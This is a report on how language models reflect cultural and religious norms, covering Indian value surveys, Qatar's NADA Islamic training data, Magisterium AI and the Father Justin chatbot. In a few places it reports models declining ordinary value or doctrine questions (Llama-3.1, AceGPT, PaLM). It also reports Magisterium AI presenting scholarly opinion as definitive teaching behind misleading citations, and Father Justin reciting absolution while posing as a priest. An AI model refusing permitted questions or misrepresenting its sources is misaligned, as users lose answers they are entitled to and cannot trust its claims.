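Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio for 117 pairs of model and question, and it was above 1 for 49 of them (42%). Larger models were not always steadier, and GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer about homosexuality under 25 of 29 alternative prompts. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B, the most sensitive model, by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. The least sensitive, one of the Chinese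 Qwen models, moved by only 0.1.

The 42% figure probably overstates how often the map is misleading. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together, which they describe as a conservative choice. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. With the study's figures, this leaves about 37 pairs above 1, or 32%.

A more basic limitation is that the "signal" is the difference between models, not between countries. If twelve models all gave the same American answer, the signal would be close to zero and the ratio enormous, but all of them would clearly be far from India. When the ratio is high, a researcher can't reliably tell one model from another but may still be able to tell a model from a country.

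#### A model with no place on the map

AceGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for Arabic speakers, is the closest equivalent in this study to the Indian models. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the map because the calculation needs all ten answers, and AceGPT gave no usable answer about national pride under any of the 30 prompts. When they filled the gap with the midpoint of the scale, only as an illustration, AceGPT landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby.

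They describe this as refusal, and suggest that safety training makes models decline the questions on which cultures differ most. That fits Llama-3.1, which gave no view on homosexuality or abortion under any of the prompts. It fits AceGPT less well, because AceGPT answered the question about national pride in five runs out of ten when the software sampled its answers more randomly. AceGPT is a small Arabic model and was asked in English, so it may have had trouble producing a number. This test can't show whether AceGPT reflects Arab values, and the illustrative position shouldn't count as evidence that it doesn't.

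Agarwal and colleagues avoided such gaps by ordering the models to answer and trying up to ten times. This put every model on the map, but some positions may rest partly on answers that the model would not normally give.

#### Which Indian findings survive

The exact distances on the map are not very reliable. Agarwal and colleagues averaged 100 answers to each question, which removes most of the random variation, but all their prompts used the same neutral tone, and averaging can't remove its effect. The ranking of Mistral 3.1 above Sarvam-M depends on exact distances, and so does the claim that Americans are closer to India than any Indian model is. The opinion questions contradict that claim, so there is little reason to repeat it.

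The broader finding, that no model sits near India, is much better supported. Nguyen and Ahmad found the same general lean in their own models, with all ten that they could place, including four Chinese ones, in the self-expression half of the map. They suspect that the lean comes as much from asking ten questions in English as from training data. The Hindi prompts are some evidence against this, because they didn't move any of the Indian models into India's corner of the map.

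The opinion results are less exposed to the objection. They use the models' probabilities directly, without random sampling, and an average over 94 questions is steadier than one over ten. Changing the nationality or language in the prompt also barely moved the averages, though nobody has tested the effect of a friendly or combative tone. The results support the modest conclusion that three of the Indian models lean towards American opinion and the other three have no particular lean.

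The noise study doesn't cover the tests of knowledge and etiquette, which have right and wrong answers. These tests are limited by their small number of questions, but they are still the best evidence on what Indian training does, because they use the same questions before and after it. In English, they show no reliable gain in knowledge of India in any pair of models.

### An average of 1.4 billion people

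All of these tests treat India as having one set of values and customs. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Common to Whom?* by asking people from the north, south, east, west and centre of the country 611 questions about everyday life, such as what to give new parents. People within each region largely agreed with one another on 132 of the questions, but all five regions gave the same answer to only 52 of these, or 39%. When asked about harvest festival games, for example, people in the south named bull-taming (*jallikattu*), while people in the centre named kite-flying.

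When eight recent general models had to choose between regional answers without knowing where each came from, all of them chose central and northern customs more often than they would have if they had chosen evenly across regions. Most chose western and eastern customs less often. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of Hindi text and Bollywood. The survey had five people per region, all recruited online, so it is only a rough guide to any one custom, but the differences between regions are large enough to matter.

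Religious minorities face a similar problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini whether a favourable or an unfavourable description of an Indian religious group was more plausible. The model tended to choose the unfavourable description for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, and the favourable one for Hindus, Sikhs and Sufis.

A model could therefore match average Indian values perfectly and still misrepresent a Parsi family in Mumbai or a village in Assam. It might even be more convincing than an American-sounding model, because its users would have less reason to suspect it. A small community that adapts an Indian model would probably inherit some of the Indian majority's norms instead of American ones. Three of the six models that Agarwal and colleagues tested were trained on only one Indian language, Hindi, so the majority already has a large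 advantage.

### Newer models and the missing retest

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data, arguing that pretraining text comes overwhelmingly from Western internet users and that fine-tuning on a small amount of translated instructions can't outweigh it. They didn't test this by varying the data, and Krutrim-2 doesn't fit their explanation well, because it still leans towards the United States even though they believe its maker pretrained it from scratch. Fine-tuning on examples written to convey particular values has shifted models elsewhere, including in Qatar, so the Indian results probably reflect the limits of translated instructions more than those of fine-tuning in general.

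Researchers now have models on which they could test the argument. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, which Sarvam AI trained from scratch on computers in India with data it had selected itself. (This is a different Agarwal, who works for India's national identity authority.) The two models do well on older tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Sarvam AI also reports results on tests of Indian languages, and other Indian developers report results on tests of cultural knowledge, but the developers mostly choose different tests and run them themselves. No published study seems to have given any of these newer models a survey of values.

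India's IT ministry tested Sarvam-M again in *Inspect India Evals* (2026). It scored 60% on "cultural knowledge", while four general models scored between 10% and 30%. But the ministry used only five questions per test, and the difference between the best and worst models was not statistically significant. The questions cover the constitution, history, health policy, farm prices and state government. A foreigner could learn the answers without sharing Indian values. The ministry also left out Mistral 3.1, so the result can't show what Sarvam-M gained from its Indian training.

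The government has selected twelve organisations to support in building Indian models. Its 2025 call for proposals favours models that fit India's languages and society, according to Agarwal and Jain. They found that only Sarvam AI has published results across several kinds of ability, and that ten of the twelve have published none in the areas they examined. Running the 94 opinion questions and 29 etiquette scenes on Sarvam-105B would cost very little. Because that model has no foreign base model, the results would help show how much of the American lean comes from foreign base models and how much from the web text that all developers collect.

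## Training a model on Islamic norms in Qatar

Most of the Indian developers fine-tuned their models on instructions translated from English. A team at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Qatar worked more slowly, paying seven experts on Islam for about a year to find questions that existing models answered badly and to write or approve better answers. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting training data, NADA (Normative Alignment Data), which contains 2,782 question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning and 5,386 preference pairs, in Arabic and English. HBKU funded the work as part of a project to build a model that "embodies the Arabic and Islamic identity".

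### The scholars' framework

The senior scholars on the team drew up a set of principles and refined it as they worked. Answers must be accurate, and may appeal to widely shared principles such as justice, honesty and the avoidance of harm. When a question calls for it, the answer should be reasoned from the Qur'an, the Sunnah (the Prophet's example) and Islamic jurisprudence, not reached by other means and then supplemented with a verse. Answers should distinguish historical practice from religious teaching. If the tradition leaves a matter to personal choice, the model does not have to recommend anything.

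The principle most relevant to inherited norms concerns questions that take one meaning of "rights", "autonomy" or "harm" for granted. An aligned answer can state that assumption and rephrase the question in terms that fit the framework. The multiple-choice tests of the Indian models could not have measured whether a model does this, because they fix the terms of each question in advance.

### One question, from failure to training data

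The experts worked in three teams, each led by a scholar with more than 15 years of academic experience. They typed questions into a web platform that showed side-by-side answers from a commercial model and two models that ran locally, one of which they planned to train. They marked each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable.

Sencar and colleagues do not reproduce any of these questions, but *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar one. It documents Fanar, Qatar's national AI platform, which HBKU also builds. In an Arabic exchange from the platform's logs, a user asks whether to keep away from their parents, who disapprove of the user's lifestyle. The reply is that it is fine to set boundaries or move away to protect one's mental health, and that nobody is owed access to one's life. Fanar's moderation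 filter rates this as safe but culturally misaligned.

Suppose an expert had put the same question to the NADA platform and rejected similar answers from all three models. She could then write a new answer, edit one of the models' answers or adapt material from other sources. She would probably write a new one, since the fault lies in the reasoning. She might point out that the question is based on the idea that disapproval is a reason to leave, as if people should keep up family ties only while their family supports them. The Qur'an tells believers not to obey parents who press them to worship other gods, but still to keep them company with kindness, so a person can disagree with parents without cutting them off. She might also ask what the parents object to, and make an exception for abuse.

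The expert's colleagues would review her answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B would then rate its clarity and completeness, and if the rating was low, the answer would go back to the team leader. A language model would then tidy the grammar and translate the text, and software would check any Qur'anic quotations against a verified copy. The question would yield one fine-tuning example and three preference pairs, each marking the expert's answer as better than one of the rejected answers. The pairs take no extra work because the experts have already made the judgements.

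The experts chose the topics, and 42% of the questions are about theology. Politics and society account for 16%, and women's rights and medical ethics for about 10% each. One team wrote roughly 100 questions on Zionism, and another devoted more than a third of its questions to correcting misconceptions about Islam. A model trained on these questions may learn more about how scholars answer critics than about how Muslims advise their neighbours.

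### The controlled comparison

Sencar and colleagues started with the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, after continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens of Arabic and English, and trained three versions of it with Fanar's existing recipe. The baseline used no NADA data, the second version used the fine-tuning answers, and the third used both the answers and the preference pairs. The NADA answers made up less than 0.2% of roughly 2.9 million fine-tuning examples.

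Each team leader then wrote 50 new questions, this time without looking for ones that models failed. All three leaders compared the models' answers to all 150 questions without knowing which model had written each one. They could prefer one answer, call a tie if both were good, or mark both as failures.

| Comparison | First model preferred (%) | Second model preferred (%) | Tie (%) | Both fail (%) |
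|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs NADA answers | 14.4 | 51.3 | 19.8 | 14.4 |
| Baseline vs NADA answers and preferences | 12.7 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 18.8 |
| NADA answers vs NADA answers and preferences | 20.9 | 28.0 | 36.4 | 14.7 |

Both NADA models beat the baseline by a margin that chance would very rarely produce. The preference data added little. The lead of 28.0% to 20.9% was not statistically significant (p = .166); two equally good models would produce a lead at least this large about one time in six. This is probably because the preference pairs cover 2,243 of the same 2,546 questions and mostly reuse the same expert answers, so the model had already been trained on the better answer in most pairs. The pairs may even have done some harm, since two of the leaders failed the third version on some questions that the second version had mostly handled adequately.

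Both NADA models kept their general ability. On twelve standard tests in Arabic and English, none of which measures safety, neither model scored more than 1.3 points below the baseline. Scores for Islamic knowledge went from 74.2% to 74.0%, and scores on a test of Arab cultural values fell by about a point. The training evidently changed how the model answers open questions but had little effect on its knowledge.

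### How much the 51.3% shows

The three assessors had developed the framework, supervised the training answers and written the test questions. Their verdicts show that the model learned much of what its teachers wanted, but not that a scholar elsewhere, or an ordinary Muslim, would prefer its answers. The assessment was blind, but the assessors had spent a year reviewing the training answers and may have recognised their style.

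Of the three team leaders, only Team 1's preferred the NADA models more often on their own team's questions than on the other teams' questions. The other two preferred them less often on their own. But the result depends heavily on which team asked the questions. All three leaders strongly preferred the model trained on NADA answers on Team 1's questions, by 80% to 7% overall. On the other 100 questions, its lead was 37% to 18%.

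The leaders also disagreed a great deal about individual answers. Sencar and colleagues measure this with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two leaders gave the same verdict, and Pₑ is how often they would have done so by chance, given how common each verdict was. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the main comparison, κ was 0.183 and the percentages in the table give a Pₑ of 34%, so two leaders gave the same verdict on about 46% of the questions. For the comparison that isolates the preference data, they agreed on 30% of the questions, compared with 28% expected by chance.

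Some of the disagreement arose because the leader of Team 1 was stricter than the other two. In the main comparison, this leader failed both answers 32% of the time, while the others did so 5% or 6% of the time. All three still preferred the NADA model overall, by 35% to 7%, 58% to 14% and 61% to 22%. That overall preference is well supported, but one person's verdict on a single answer is weak evidence.

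The NADA model won 51.3% of all judgements, or 78% if ties and cases where both models failed are left out. The 51.3% is the fairer figure to quote, because the baseline was already good in the 20% of judgements that were ties, and in another 14% a year of expert work had still not produced an adequate answer.

Length is a bigger problem, because longer answers tended to win and the model trained on NADA answers wrote 340 words on average, compared with the baseline's 152. Sencar and colleagues reply that the framework requires context and competing views, which take space. That is reasonable, but the assessors were told to put factual accuracy first and consistency with the framework second, followed by qualities such as completeness and usefulness. A careful secular answer of 340 words might have beaten the baseline too. To test this, the team would need to train another model on equally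 long answers to the same questions, written without the framework.

### Answers that a model wrote

The experts took 543 of the 2,782 answers (19.5%) word for word from language models. For Team 2, the share was 47%. Models contributed more than this, because the answers counted as "human" include some model answers that an expert only lightly edited. HBKU also paid by the sample, which gave experts a reason to approve a passable answer rather than write a new one.

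An expert approved every answer, so open contradictions of the framework should be rare. Subtler habits are harder to catch, such as the order of an answer's points or a preference for therapeutic vocabulary. The later steps could add more, since a language model polished and translated all the answers, and the team leaders looked again only at answers selected based on Gemma's ratings.

The results on Team 2's questions suggest that this may matter. The NADA model led on them by only 33% to 21%, which was not significant. It may have learned less from answers copied from models. But Team 2 asked mostly about theology, and its questions often produced ties, which suggests that the baseline already did fairly well on that subject. Training a separate model on each team's answers would help separate the two explanations.

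The rest of the fine-tuning data, more than 99%, came from Fanar's general recipe. According to Abbas and colleagues, much of it consists of public data sets translated into Arabic and text generated by models such as Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. NADA's effect on the answers is striking for such a small share of the data. But on topics the experts did not cover, the model has to rely mostly on examples from other sources.

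### Scholars or public opinion

Sencar and colleagues chose a scholarly framework for handling values on which people disagree. They also considered a model that presents a range of views, one that lets each user choose the values it applies, and one that follows the opinions of a particular population. They state that NADA does not represent what Muslims at large believe.

The choice suits Islamic jurisprudence, where a ruling rests on sources and reasoning rather than on how many people agree with it. Opinion polls give percentages without reasons, and a community may not want a model to repeat the majority's answer, as with the Indian question about military rule. A scholar can also reason about a new medical treatment that no pollster has asked about.

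But people also live by customs that no jurist wrote down. Families in Dakar and Jakarta may follow the same ruling on marriage and hold very different weddings, and only 7% of NADA's questions concern culture and lifestyle. The seven experts answer to a university, and Sencar and colleagues accept that another panel might have judged some questions differently. A poll would at least include the views of people whom no university would appoint to a panel.

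*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) describes ArabPref, a set of preference data on social behaviour across the Arab world, with topics specific to each country. This data could teach a model how Moroccan manners differ from Egyptian ones. It would not teach the model to explain whether a custom is a religious duty, which NADA's answers are meant to do.

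### Schools of law and minorities within Islam

Sunni Muslims follow four main schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), and Shi'i Muslims have their own. The schools can define the same term differently. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) gives the example of *wajib*, which most schools use as a synonym for *fard* (an obligation), while Hanafi jurists give it a separate meaning. A model that confuses the two usages could misstate how binding a duty is.

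Under NADA's framework, a model should mention legitimate alternatives and say which positions have consensus, majority or minority support. It should not present a disputed ruling as universal or treat every opinion as equally strong. The experts also objected to answers that cited disagreement to avoid the question. These rules are sensible, but they leave the experts to decide which disagreements are legitimate. Sencar and colleagues do not say which schools the seven experts follow or whether any of them is Shi'i. They also dropped a small number of examples on which reviewers could not agree, so the model was not trained on some of the hardest cases.

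*IslamicMMLU* (2026) can be used to check a model for a hidden preference among the four Sunni schools. It has 800 questions on which the schools differ, each with one option per school, so a model with no preference would choose each school about 200 times. Suppose a model chose the Hanafi option 260 times and each of the others 180 times. The chi-squared statistic, which is the sum of the squared differences from 200 divided by 200, would be (60² + 3 × 20²) / 200 = 24. Chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so this model would clearly lean Hanafi. Sencar and colleagues did not run such a test on their models. The test would not cover Shi'i law, but *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) draws on both Sunni and Shi'i law.

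Fanar's question-answering service for Islamic topics uses fixed rules to handle some disagreements between schools of law. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an inheritance calculator that shows different divisions side by side when the schools disagree, for example the Hanafi division next to the majority's, so that users can follow their own school. But the calculator covers only Sunni law. If a man leaves one daughter and one brother, Sunni law gives each of them half, while the main Shi'i school gives everything to the daughter. A Shi'i family that relied on the calculator would therefore deprive her of half her inheritance. People used the service about 1.9 million times in less than a year. Its makers advise users to consult a qualified scholar on serious personal matters.

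### Fanar and ALLaM

NADA and Fanar-Sadiq are part of a larger effort by Gulf states to have their own models. HBKU runs the Fanar 2.0 platform on its own machines, and Abbas and colleagues call it sovereign, "with no dependency on external AI providers". But the developers built its main language model, Fanar-27B, by continuing to pretrain Google's Gemma 3 27B on about 120 billion tokens, and they list OpenAI's GPT-4o among the models that scored and filtered their training data.

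For Fanar's cultural training, the team sorted user-flagged answers by theme and generated good and bad versions of replies on each theme. It used models without safety training to write the bad ones. The table compares the result with other models.

| Model | Starting point | Islamic knowledge (%) | Cultural alignment (Fanar team's own test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-27B | Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 4.32 |
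| Gemma 3 27B, Google's chat version | Gemma 3 27B | 83.4 | 3.34 |
| ALLaM 7B | trained from scratch | 84.6 | 4.10 |
| Jais-2 70B | trained from scratch | 89.0 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta's own model | 86.8 | 3.27 |

Jais-2, an Arabic model, scores highest on knowledge of Islam but no better than Google's model on cultural alignment. Fanar scores far higher on alignment than Google's chat version, although both were built from the same base model. This suggests that later training matters more than where the base model came from. The evidence is limited because Fanar's developers designed the cultural test around their own goals and used closed commercial models to grade it. Fanar also scored lower in mathematics, with 81% on one set of problems compared with 89% for Google's version.

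The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body, introduced ALLaM, the Saudi counterpart, in 2024. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) report in *ALLaM* that adding Arabic vocabulary and training on mixed text taught a model Arabic without damaging its English. More than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped to compile the training data, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), so the state helped to shape ALLaM's norms from pretraining onwards.

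By August 2025 the company HUMAIN was running a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM as a closed chat service. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, calls this version "culturally grounded". Three American models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, judged its 115 answers to 23 prompts.

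## Magisterium AI and Catholic teaching

Magisterium AI is a chatbot that answers questions about Catholicism. It relies on retrieval, combining a library of Church documents with another company's general model, whereas the Qatari team retrained a model to answer from Islamic sources. *Magisterium* is the Latin term for the Catholic Church's authority to teach and for the teaching itself, but the chatbot belongs to Longbeard, a private, for-profit company. Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, is a convert who once worked for the Archdiocese of Toronto.

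Sanders launched the service in July 2023. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) reports that by late April 2025, about 510,000 people in 165 countries had used it and sent it two million prompts, but only 353 had paid accounts. Longbeard also lets other developers build on the system, as the prayer app Hallow does, so a mistake can reach people who have never visited Longbeard's site.

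### A Church library and borrowed models

At launch the library held about 600 documents, including the Catechism (the official summary of doctrine) and the Code of Canon Law. It had grown to 27,000 by the time of The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025), and to more than 32,000 by May 2026. Longbeard added some of the documents because of how people used the service. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, an interview from late 2025, Sanders recalls expecting questions about doctrine, but users soon began describing their own lives and asking what the Church would tell them. The models of the time were bad at applying general principles to a particular person, so Longbeard added papal homilies and audiences, in which popes had done this for centuries. Sanders says these additions made a huge difference.

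The base model has changed several times. Longbeard began with OpenAI's models and tried Google's PaLM, but dropped it because it refused some questions about Church teaching. It moved to Anthropic's Claude and then to Google's later Gemini models. At the time of the interview it was using an open model that Sanders calls "OSS", presumably OpenAI's GPT-OSS. By May 2026 it was using a mixture of Gemini and GPT models, according to Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*. Sanders says he would switch again "in a heartbeat" if another model did better on Longbeard's own tests of fidelity to Church teaching.

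A great advantage of retrieval is that the model can be switched while the library stays the same. But a new model may give different answers from the same library. PaLM's refusals are a clear example of inherited norms that a library can't correct, because if a model declines to discuss a subject, it makes no difference which passages it has received.

By Sanders's own account, Magisterium AI's models came from general AI companies and receive Church documents only when someone asks a question. Longbeard's publicity obscures this. In a 2026 post, the company contrasts its product with a secular AI in a "Catholic wrapper" and describes it as "trained exclusively on authoritative Church documents". The system also draws on information from outside its library. Ang got well-informed answers about whether a Catholic should watch *Titanic* or *Game of Thrones*, and for the 2024 film *Conclave*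 the system relied largely on a web search.

### What retrieval controls

Magisterium AI answers questions using a library of documents that Longbeard has chosen. When a user asks a question, search software selects passages that seem relevant. For the most sensitive subjects, Longbeard makes sure that certain documents are always included. The base model then uses the passages and Longbeard's instructions to write an answer, which the user sees with links to its sources.

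Longbeard therefore controls which sources are available and whether readers can check them. It leaves much of the third step to the base model, which has to determine which passage matters most, what to do if two conflict, how certain to sound, and what to write when the passages don't cover the question.

Ang, a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, found a case of this last kind. He asked Magisterium AI about three papal bulls, dated between 1400 and 1489, that allowed abbots who were not bishops to ordain their monks, although canon law reserves ordination to bishops. It answered that popes had made exceptions for the pastoral needs of monasteries. This is plausible, but the only source it cited was the Code of Canon Law. The explanation probably came from the base model's general knowledge, and a reader who saw the citation could easily assume that the Code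 supported all of it.

The search step can also go wrong. Ang asked about blessings and told the system to disregard *Fiducia Supplicans*, a 2023 Vatican declaration on the subject, but the system cited it anyway. Search software that matches passages by topic tends to handle negation badly, so naming the document may have made the search more likely to retrieve it.

In a third case, the search found a real and relevant passage, but the answer was still poor. In 2023 a user asked why women cannot be priests, and Magisterium AI cited a passage published under Thomas Aquinas's name that describes women as being in a "state of subjection". A priest who used this passage today would offend many people without explaining the Church's present reasoning. Longbeard has since corrected the problem. When Ang asked the question again in May 2025, the answer drew on the Catechism and a 1994 letter by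 John Paul II.

Ang still preferred Magisterium AI to ChatGPT on all three difficult questions he used to compare them, though only slightly on one. On the question about abbots, ChatGPT declared that such ordinations would be invalid, but the Church has never declared this. The test was small, and Longbeard gave Ang access to confidential material for his study, but retrieval does seem to have helped.

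### The answer on women deacons

The most detailed public criticism of Magisterium AI concerns deacons, ordained ministers who can baptise and preach but cannot say Mass. In *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, a Religion News Service article also published by the National Catholic Reporter, Phyllis Zagano (2025) describes asking it three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. Zagano is a scholar who has long argued for ordaining women as deacons, so she knows the sources well but is not neutral.

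Magisterium AI replied that "the Church definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons". It added that no woman had ever been sacramentally ordained as a deacon, which Zagano considers contrary to the evidence. It also described deacons, like priests and bishops, as signs of Christ the head, whereas Zagano writes that the Church describes deacons as acting in the person of Christ the servant. It cited two recent articles from a conservative academic journal as support.

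The articles were available because Longbeard includes scholarly works alongside official teaching. Selecting them was reasonable, since they seem to deal with exactly this subject. The answer also mentioned the final document of the Synod on Synodality, a worldwide Church consultation, but treated it as concerning only ministries that do not require ordination. Zagano objects that the synod discussed ordination itself and that the question remained open. The base model had both an official text and scholars' opinions to draw on, and it presented the scholars' conclusion as Church teaching.

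The word "definitively" makes this a serious mistake, because a reader who trusted the answer would conclude that the debate was over. Ang explains that Catholics must hold definitive teaching as settled, while much of what popes and bishops teach requires respectful acceptance but not an act of faith.

Zagano spotted the problem because she recognised the journal in the citations, which most users would not. She suspects that Longbeard's programmers favour documents they like, and finds that some other answers lean to the right, though she was satisfied with those on Covid vaccines and homosexuality. Her evidence cannot show whether the slant came from the choice of documents, Longbeard's instructions or the base model. Longbeard could find out by giving the same passages to several base models and checking which still wrote "definitively".

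Sanders usually defends the chatbot by saying it is only a reference tool. Catholic News Service asked him about the risks of trusting an AI system with complicated pastoral questions (*Catholic chat bot*, 2024). The article gives the example of whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship. Magisterium AI had answered "no", despite recent Vatican guidance that allowed priests to use their judgement. Sanders replied that the answers "may not be perfect" and that people should talk to a human being if one seems wrong. That advice is little help to a user who has no reason to suspect a mistake.

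He defended the name more fully after New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI* attacked one of his lectures. Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* quotes his reply: "The AI is not the Magisterium". He argues that the name refers to the library, and that a law library is not a judge. Unlike a law library, however, Magisterium AI writes its own answers about what the Church teaches. Public Discourse (2025) objects to the name for a similar reason, and warns that quick advice with Church citations "risks transferring authority from the Church to a machine".

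### Why adding documents is not enough

Ang also examined more than 350 responses to Longbeard's feedback form, and the library was the most common subject. One user wanted it to contain only official teaching. Ang disagrees, because popes and councils have not settled every question people ask, such as what "fire" symbolises in Matthew 3:11. When he asked why the Holy Spirit had to come after Jesus's ascension, Magisterium AI cited three official texts and wrote seven vague paragraphs. He found a better two-paragraph answer on the website of Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the faith. The answer's author had recognised a passage in the Letter to the Hebrews as the key text.

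A broader library, however, creates the difficulty Zagano found, because the system must give each text the right weight. Ang proposes three criteria. *Recency* means the 1983 Code of Canon Law replaces the 1917 one. *Authority* means Aquinas often counts for more than later, lesser theologians. *Form* means a teaching may remain valid when its old wording does not, as with "state of subjection".

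These criteria can conflict. On the death penalty, recency favours the revised Catechism, which rejects it, while authority might favour Aquinas, who defended it. Magisterium AI handled this well by explaining how the doctrine had developed since the thirteenth century. Ang concludes that a Catholic AI needs a thorough understanding of Scripture, theology, the history of ideas and changes in language. Longbeard can add books on all of these, but using them well still depends on the base model's judgement, most of which it acquired from other sources.

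Sanders is more optimistic. He thinks Catholic teaching is consistent enough for Longbeard to express its fundamentals as formal rules and check every answer against them automatically. These checks could catch an answer that denied the resurrection. They would be much less useful on questions about women deacons, where people disagree about what the rule is and how firmly the Church teaches it.

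### Ephrem, a model trained from scratch

Longbeard does not think retrieval is enough either, so it is developing its own language model, Ephrem. Sanders believes there is "no way to truly achieve alignment" with a model that another company has pretrained. He worries that such a model infers each user's values and adapts to them, and that it may answer well 99% of the time and then produce something outrageous. Longbeard also tried fine-tuning, but he says it failed on unusual questions. HBKU's team had better results with its Islamic training data. Longbeard has not published its experiments, so it is hard to tell why they failed. The company also has a commercial motive for building Ephrem, since a small model of its own would be cheaper to run.

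In late 2025 the second version of Ephrem had 3 billion parameters. According to Sanders, it scored 50% better than the next comparable model on Longbeard's own test of fidelity. It was weaker at reasoning and at languages other than English, which a model can't learn well from Church texts alone. Longbeard therefore added outside data and tried to train the model to use it only for those skills, while relying on the Catholic texts for matters of belief. Sanders calls this "a messy process". He is happy to include mathematics and computer code, where answers can be checked, but wants to exclude outside material from the humanities.

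He also expects Ephrem to pass questions it can't answer to a leading general model, then check whether the reply conflicts with Church teaching. Training from scratch would therefore give Longbeard more control over religious answers without ending its dependence on other companies. This check can reject an answer that contradicts doctrine, but it may miss what a secular answer leaves out.

In April 2026 Longbeard's home page still listed Ephrem as "Coming 2026", but by June ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) gave the date as 2027. The home page promised doctrinal accuracy that general models could not guarantee. Under the newer plans, Ephrem would also identify teachings and saints relevant to a user's situation and recommend prayers, habits or virtues, which Sanders compares to "putting a saint in your pocket".

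This is hard to reconcile with Sanders's defence of Magisterium AI as a library, because a library does not tell a reader which virtue to work on. In an interview with Shiner (2026), *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, he lists false affection from AI models as one of the three main dangers to the Church.

### Who can speak for the Church

In Catholic doctrine, the pope and the bishops in union with him have authority to interpret the faith, and each bishop is the official teacher in his diocese. Longbeard has no such authority, and the Vatican has not formally approved Magisterium AI. Some priests have supported it as individuals. Philip Larrey, who sits on its advisory board, endorses it in Boston College's *The Catholic Church and AI*. On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI* lists the bioethicist Michael Baggot as a member of Magisterium AI's scholarly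 board.

Church institutions have also worked with the company. The Pontifical Oriental Institute made its library available for scanning, and the Pontifical Gregorian University collaborates with Longbeard on a digitisation centre in Rome. The university also hosts the Builders AI Forum, which Sanders founded. Pope Leo XIV sent the forum a message in 2025 calling for "moral discernment". *Matthew Harvey Sanders on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026) describes Sanders as a guest at the Vatican launch of Leo's encyclical on AI. This involvement shows that Church leaders want Catholics to help develop the technology, but it does not amount to approval of the chatbot's answers.

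In May 2026 Leo approved a Vatican commission on AI with members from seven departments and academies. Its president, Cardinal Michael Czerny, told Shiner (2026) for *Catholic AI* that technologies are "never neutral" because their developers shape them. Sanders makes a similar argument against relying on systems that the Church does not control: "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say". Sanders's point also applies to Longbeard, and the company plans to earn money by recommending publishers' books and videos alongside its answers, which would give it a financial interest in what people read next.

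Sanders wants the commission to create a test of how faithfully AI models present Church teaching. He made the proposal in Crux, a Catholic news site that Longbeard has sponsored for many years. A test from the Vatican would carry more weight than one from a company that sells such models. But to write the answer key, the commission would have to decide what the Church teaches on each question and how settled that teaching is. For example, the question of women deacons is unsettled, so a model should lose marks for answering confidently either way.

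### The short career of Father Justin

In April 2024 Catholic Answers launched Father Justin, an animated chatbot in a Roman collar, and within days Catholics objected strongly to its posing as a priest. The Lamp's *Electric Priest* reports that about two hours of questions on subjects such as papal heresy and abortion produced no answer that gave reasonable grounds for complaint. The chatbot normally explained that it could not perform a priest's functions, but when other users asked for absolution, it recited the formula priests use to forgive sins. One user reported that it had approved of baptising someone with Gatorade.

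*Keeping it real* (Catholic World Report, 2024) recounts that Catholic Answers "laicized" its AI character Father Justin within a week, after almost universal protest. The character returned as Justin, a "virtual apologist" in a blue blazer. Its knowledge of doctrine had been fairly good, but Catholics believe that only a priest can give absolution, so a machine's recitation of the words, even if perfect, has no effect and could deceive a penitent.

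Magisterium AI avoids the role of priest. When the interviewer for The Cognitive Revolution asked whether he could confess to it, it told him to go to a priest. But its mistakes may be harder to correct than Father Justin's. Anyone could see that Father Justin was dressed as a priest, but it takes a specialist to notice when Magisterium AI presents a journal article as Church teaching.

### Where a way of life is at stake

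A Catholic family may be a minority in its own town or school, even though the Church has more than a billion members and its survival hardly depends on a chatbot. The family's children may take their religious questions to an AI model before they ask a parent or priest. Commonweal describes digital Catholicism as increasingly central to the religious experience of many young people. Sanders sees the Church's mission as keeping the faith "intact from one generation to the next", and a tool that presents Church teaching accurately could help with that.

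The question is more pressing for the Eastern Catholic churches, which accept the pope's authority but have their own liturgies, laws and customs. Many of their members live far from the Middle East, Ukraine or India, where their traditions developed. The scanned library of the Pontifical Oriental Institute could be very useful to them, because few emigrant parishes have such books. It could also help scholars recover practices that a community has lost.

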